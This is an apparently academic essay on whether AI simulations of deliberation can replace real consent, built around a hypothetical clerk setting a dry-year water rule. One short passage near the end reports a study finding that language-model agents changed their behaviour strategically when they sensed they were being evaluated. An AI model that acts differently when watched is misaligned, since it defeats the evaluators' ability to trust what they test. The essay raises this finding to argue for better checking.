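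The clerk also needs to know how far to trust a report of unanimity. Suppose half the norms she tests are acceptable to all 20 parties, and each of the others has one objector. The simulator will report unanimity for all the good norms and for 40 per cent of the bad ones. A report of unanimity therefore has a 71 per cent chance of being correct. That is better than the 50 per cent she started with, but much lower than most people would expect from a simulator described as "98 per cent accurate".

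Another simulator might have the same 98 per cent accuracy but be equally likely to misjudge an acceptor or an objector. It would hardly ever miss a lone objector, but it would sometimes invent objections. When all 20 parties would accept a norm, it would report at least one refusal about a third of the time. This error is much better for the clerk, because she can visit the household that supposedly refuses and ask, whereas a false report of unanimity doesn't tell her whom to visit.

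To judge a simulator for this purpose, researchers would have to collect norms that real people had objected to, where others recognised the objections as serious. They would then count how often the simulator found the objection and the reason behind it, and, separately, how many objections it made up. The scores of 71.7 and 86 per cent for digital twins are averages over many ordinary questions, so they don't measure either of these. Even a good result would cover only objections that somebody had recorded, so the test would have missed the seasonal workers' complaint about their sheds, which nobody in the valley had thought to ask about.

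## Would an accurate AI simulation meet the standard?

Today's simulators miss objections and exaggerate agreement, but engineers may fix that. Suppose the clerk gets a simulator that always correctly predicts what the people of the valley would say. She uses it to run a conversation about combining the 14 per cent limit with a fund for lean seasons, and every simulated party accepts the rule. This seems to show what the valley ought to do, though she hasn't consulted anyone who lives there.

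A simulator can be right about what people would say at a real meeting, or about what they would say under ideal conditions. Low and colleagues cite a definition by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), on which an AI agent represents a person faithfully if it brings the group to the same result she would have reached herself. A simulator could satisfy that definition by copying everything that goes wrong at real meetings. If fishing families in debt would keep quiet in the village hall, their simulated counterparts would keep quiet too. The clerk also needs to know what the same people would say if they had the facts, feared nobody and cared about one another's wants. We can suppose for now that her simulator also gets this right.

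### What the clerk would learn

On the evidential view, an accurate simulation is exactly as good as evidence as the conversation itself. A doctor who could predict a thermometer's reading with certainty would not need the thermometer, but her predictions would include its errors. If people's endorsement of a rule would raise the chance that it is right from 50 to 75 per cent, so would a perfect prediction that they would endorse it.

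The clerk has a stronger case on the ideal constitutive view, which holds that a rule is correct because everyone would endorse it under ideal conditions. She knows that they would endorse this one. Her simulation lets her find out that the rule is correct without making it correct, just as a chemist's calculation can show that sugar is soluble without making it soluble. Anyone who holds this view and still denies that she knows the rule is correct needs a further argument.

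Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, quotes Habermas's claim that justifying a norm "requires that a real discourse be carried out", so an argument in one person's head is not enough. Part of Habermas's reason is that only a shared discussion can give people "the knowledge that they have collectively become convinced of something". The simulation can't give the households that knowledge, because they haven't become convinced of anything, and the clerk knows only that they would be. The households lose the ability to treat the rule as their own conclusion, but the rule is no less correct if the ideal formula is true.

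If actual agreement makes a norm correct, the simulation cannot settle the matter, just as a perfect poll cannot elect a mayor. Lawyers have a similar dispute about contracts. On the "objective" theory, people are bound by what they outwardly said and signed, whatever they privately intended. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the 'Objective' Theory of Contracts*, considers contracts between language models and concludes that outward agreement should matter to the law only as evidence of what somebody meant. If Toomey is right, two models could draft and "sign" a water treaty between the farms and the fishing families without creating a real treaty.

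What the clerk learns is less clear if people's wants take shape as they talk. Suppose she runs the conversation 1,000 times and changes only who speaks first. In 620 runs the parties settle on 14 per cent with the fund, in 310 they settle on 12 per cent without it, and in 70 they never agree. The simulator can be accurate about this spread of outcomes, much as a forecaster can be right that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, but the clerk wanted to know which rule everyone would accept. The 14 per cent rule's higher total is a poor reason to choose it, because the total may only show that talkative residents like to begin with the fund.

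An accurate simulation can also produce wants that the actual people don't have. In most runs, the simulated boat owner hears her neighbour regret selling his boat and comes to want a guaranteed flow in the river. The actual boat owner hasn't heard this and wants compensation. If the council gives her the flow, it acts on a want she would have had instead of the one she has. The council could tell her the neighbour's story and see whether she changes her mind, but then it would be starting a real conversation.

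### What no meeting could do

Defenders of simulation can point out that the ideal conversation would never take place anyway. A simulation can include the town at the river's mouth, workers who are away all winter, and someone to speak for whoever lives in the valley in 2250. It can also remove the effects of rank. The bomber crews who ignored their gunners' right answers might have listened if the pilots had given the same answers. The clerk can have an orchard owner make a seasonal worker's argument and see whether it then succeeds. She can also leave out one party at a time to find out whose reasons the agreement depends on. Nobody could do this properly with real people, because they would remember the earlier discussions.

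Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also note, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, that it is rarely feasible to bring together everyone a decision affects, so they want AI systems to approximate the agreement those people would reach. A system can apply a rule that earlier agreements produced, which takes little computation, or it can model each party and simulate their bargaining, which takes more and suits unusual cases with high stakes.

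One of their examples is a town that forbids noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, a system that applied the rule according to its purpose would allow the party. But these neighbours have actually agreed, so the example supports finding out what people have consented to and gives little support to simulating their consent. Levine and colleagues also say that actual bargaining is particularly important in new situations that involve many parties and call for a definite agreement, a description that fits the dry-year rule fairly well.

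Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, want simulations to support human judgement without replacing it. They have a model invent ten people with different positions on an issue, ask it who is missing, revise the cast and have the characters develop policy options and discuss the advantages and drawbacks of each. They imagine a health official who practises with such simulations before the next pandemic. When a new virus appears, she generates a discussion in minutes, spends an hour editing a five-page summary and collects comments from affected communities within 72 hours. The clerk could do the same in a sudden drought, which would give the fishing families a specific summary to dispute.

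Rountree and Gastil, citing Lafont, reject full replacement as an "anti-democratic shortcut", partly because they doubt that AI can reason properly about morality. A perfect simulator would make that doubt less pressing, since the clerk would only need it to predict how people reason. But they also think that officials should engage real people on issues that affect them, and even a perfect simulator wouldn't do that. Their proposal is sensible partly because it doesn't rely on a simulation alone to meet the standard.

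A small trial shows how this more modest use might work. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool given to 19 students at an assembly on campus sustainability. The tool transcribed their discussion and invented people whose views were missing from it, often local shopkeepers or the university's maintenance staff. Some groups then added questions about small businesses to their list for an expert panel. The trial had no comparison group, so the students might have thought of shopkeepers anyway. One delegate warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The maintenance staff worked at the same university, so the organisers could have invited one of them.

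### Can a language model take part in discourse?

Suppose the simulated boat owner says that she can live with 14 per cent. A real speaker who said this would be making Habermas's three validity claims, to truth, rightness and sincerity. Monti argues that a language model can make none of them on its own account, because it has no experience of the river, no part in the valley's social relationships, and no inner state for the words to express. He calls such systems "linguistic machines", meaning that they perform like speakers but cannot answer for what they say. He adds that a chatbot whose developers ban certain words cannot contest or revise the ban.

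That last point is only partly convincing, since current chatbots will criticise their own instructions when asked, though they cannot repeal them. Whether a model could have inner states is also disputed. But a defender of simulation can grant everything Monti says, because a simulation can predict something without reproducing it, as a weather model can forecast a storm without producing one. The clerk claims only that the boat owner would accept the rule, not that the model does.

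*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) suggests a further reply. A machine's sentence can enter a human conversation even if the machine doesn't understand it, because people interpret it, answer it and build on it. If the model produces the argument that a dead orchard takes ten years to replace, a farmer who repeats it to his neighbours makes the claims that the model could not make, and has to defend them.

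Someone also has to answer for the transcript as a whole. Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, gives this responsibility to the people who develop, use and spread such texts. They should disclose that an AI wrote them and check what they assert. The clerk could therefore sign the transcript and answer for its accuracy, but not for the boat owner's commitments. A real boat owner who accepts a limit undertakes to respect it, and her neighbours may reproach her if she breaks it, but they can't do so if a model only predicted that she would accept it.

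Even if perfectly sincere, a conscious machine could not make the boat owner's promise for her, and neither could a gifted actress who knew her well. The objection therefore applies however much language models improve, because it depends on their not being the boat owner. For the same reason, it does not count against using them to predict what she would say.

### Jobs that nobody can delegate

In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) consider using language models to help run democratic decisions, including by predicting people's preferences. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable apart from their results, so automating them loses something even when the results are good. They also think that people with unequal power and deep disagreements need fair and transparent procedures for settling them. In the valley, a farmer who loses a vote can count the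 hands and campaign to reverse the decision, but if he loses to a simulation, he learns only that he would have agreed under better conditions. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions, though they see good uses for them elsewhere.

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* focuses more on what taking part does to people. It cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that juries in nineteenth-century America were slower than judges and made more mistakes about the law, but taught jurors to take responsibility for their actions. If a simulation spared the valley's residents a winter of meetings, they would also lose practice in governing themselves.

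In law, too, a perfect simulator would leave the question of legitimacy open. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, calls accuracy and transparency the "easy" problems of AI-made law because people can at least imagine solving them. The "hard" problem is whether such law can have the legitimacy of human-made law.

The clerk could reply that these writers are discussing government, whereas she is asking a moral question. A calculator gives right answers even though it doesn't train mathematicians. The reply is fair as long as her report stays in her office. Once councillors read that every household would accept the rule, they may see little point in a hearing. If people lose practice in holding real conversations, that could eventually affect the moral question too, because checking the simulator will require real conversations to compare it with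 and people who know how to hold them.

### Who controls the transcript?

A person who consents normally agrees to something specific, can foresee roughly what will follow and can change her mind. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that generative AI disrupts all three, because a model can turn data a person handed over once into endless new representations of her. For example, a boat owner who answered a council survey about her catch did not agree to be simulated in a conversation where her character gives part of it away.

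The clerk could publish the transcript and let people strike out anything it attributes to them, as Low and colleagues let users withdraw their delegates' opinions. She could also replace named neighbours with types, such as "a family that rents its boat". The delegate who criticised Fulay and Roy's tool suggested that it raise missing points without inventing a detailed person who holds them. These are good precautions, but the more the clerk relies on corrections, the more her simulation becomes a way of consulting real people. The complaint applies just as much to a human who speaks for people not yet born.

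The clerk also decides who takes part and what counts as an ideal agreement, even if the model then predicts perfectly. Levine and colleagues aim at mutual benefit, while granting that other aims are possible. One of their formulas takes each party's gain compared with having no agreement, multiplies the gains together and picks the arrangement with the largest product. Suppose one farmer and one boat owner negotiate for their two sides, and both would gain something from ending the quarrel:

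| | 14 per cent with a fund | 12 per cent without a fund |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer's gain | 30 | 20 |
| Boat owner's gain | 6 | 10 |
| Gains added together | 36 | 30 |
| Gains multiplied together | 180 | 200 |

The fund wins if the clerk adds the gains but loses to the lower limit if she multiplies them. The lower limit also wins, by 2,800 to 2,400, if she adds the gains of all 40 farm households and 200 fishing households. Even if her simulator predicted everyone's gains exactly, the result would still depend on how she combined them. The formula that multiplies gains also favours whoever would do best without an agreement, which helps the farms because they control the sluices. Kitcher denies that everyone has to gain, and Habermas distinguishes moral agreement from bargaining, so neither would accept this formula's result as the verdict of an ideal conversation.

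*AI Enters Public Discourse* also discusses Habermas's worry that genetically designed children could not relate to their designers as equals. He observed that "only persons born, not persons made" had so far taken part in social life. Monti sees a parallel with language models. The parallel is even closer for a simulated party, because the clerk can write a more agreeable fishing family if she wants one. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) argues that regulators need ways to identify whose positions a model reproduces and whose it suppresses. A bias in a widely used model could affect simulations in many valleys at once.

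People who organise real assemblies also choose the experts, the agenda and the chairman. A defender of simulation can add that the clerk can vary these choices and show how they affect the result, whereas an assembly meets only once. Rountree and Gastil want anyone who runs a simulation to disclose the software, training data, instructions, number of runs and how the results influenced the decision. Disclosing the number of runs would stop a clerk from running ten and publishing only the most convenient. Rountree and Gastil admit that commercial developers often don't disclose their training data. Still, if the dry-year rule won acceptance under many reasonable settings and with several models, it would be hard to dismiss the result as the clerk's invention.

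### Checking a conversation that never happened

The discussion so far has assumed that the simulator is accurate. Rountree and Gastil suggest checking existing simulators by comparing their simulations with evidence from human deliberation. This is a good test of whether a simulator can predict real meetings, but it cannot directly test predictions about an ideal conversation, because nobody has ever recorded one. A simulator that matched every meeting in the valley might only reproduce how people talk when they are tired and in debt, rather than how they would talk under ideal conditions.

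Physicists have a similar problem because frictionless surfaces do not exist, but they can make a surface smoother and check whether the results get closer to the prediction. People in the valley could likewise suspend the fishing families' debts before one meeting, allow private answers at the next, and then bring in a hydrologist both sides trust. If the simulator correctly predicted how people's views changed each time, the clerk would have some reason to trust its predictions for conditions slightly better than those of the best meeting so far. But while people can usually agree which of two surfaces is smoother, Habermas and Kitcher would disagree about whether a fishing family that stopped mentioning God had moved closer to the ideal.

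Levine and colleagues' tests included 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide, for example, whether to open a protected file belonging to a research partner it cannot reach. In half the cases, following the usual rule gave the wrong answer. Models that simulated bargaining between the parties were almost always right, but the researchers had written the correct answers themselves by working out what an ideal agreement would be. The experiment shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't establish whether actual research partners would agree.

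A simulator may also behave differently during a test. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that agents built from language models adapted strategically when the setting suggested that an institution was evaluating them. The clerk should therefore also check runs that contain no sign of an evaluation.

Objections from real people are probably the most useful check, but the clerk could dismiss any objection by saying that the household would have agreed under better conditions. To prevent this, she should have the simulator predict the objections too. For example, it might predict that the boat owner will refuse the rule today but accept it after seeing a survey of the catch. The council can then show the owner the survey. If the owner still refuses, the simulator was wrong, and the clerk may not defend its prediction by adding a new condition.

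### One household objects

Suppose the clerk reports that everyone would accept the 14 per cent rule with the fund, and then one fishing household objects. The objection alone shows very little. If each of the 240 households has an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a good rule because of a misunderstanding or an old grudge, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one will object.

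The household's reason could show much more. Suppose the fund pays boat owners, and this household rents its boat, so it would lose part of its catch and receive nothing. The clerk searches the transcript and finds that nobody mentioned renters. If she was 90 per cent sure of her report, and if a serious new reason turns up for one in twenty good rules and half of bad ones, her confidence should fall to 47 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much one good objection can outweigh. What the objection implies about the rule depends on which view of correctness is right:

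| View | The household has a good reason that nobody considered | The household refuses only out of spite |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal endorsement is evidence | The report loses most of its force, and the reason itself counts against the rule. | The rule is probably still right. |
| Ideal endorsement makes a norm correct | An ideal conversation would have considered the reason, so the rule was probably never correct. | The rule is still correct if the household would drop its spite under ideal conditions. |
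| Actual agreement makes a norm correct | The rule is not correct, because the household has not agreed. | The rule is not correct, for the same reason. |
| Wants take shape in conversation | The households need to talk before anyone can say what they would all accept. | The rule may be one of several that everyone could come to accept, but nobody has chosen it yet. |

On the actual-agreement view, the rule was not correct even before the household objected, because the other 239 had not agreed to anything. On the two ideal views, the clerk can repair the rule by letting the fund pay renters, and then test it again. Her simulation would have been useful, though partly because somebody read the report and disagreed with it.

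Legitimacy is separate from correctness on both ideal views, and also when wants take shape in conversation. The clerk's report gives nobody the right to impose the rule, but the household may have to obey if the council adopts it after a hearing and a vote. Someone who thinks actual agreement makes a norm correct may also think it makes the norm binding. The rule would then be neither correct nor legitimate until the household agreed. A spiteful household could escape any rule it disliked by refusing to agree, which is one reason few communities work this way.

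On Darwall's and Forst's accounts, the council would still owe the household a reply. "The simulation shows that you would agree" is inadequate because it predicts the household's response without giving a reason for the rule. If the transcript contains an argument that would persuade the household, the council can put that argument to them and listen to the answer.
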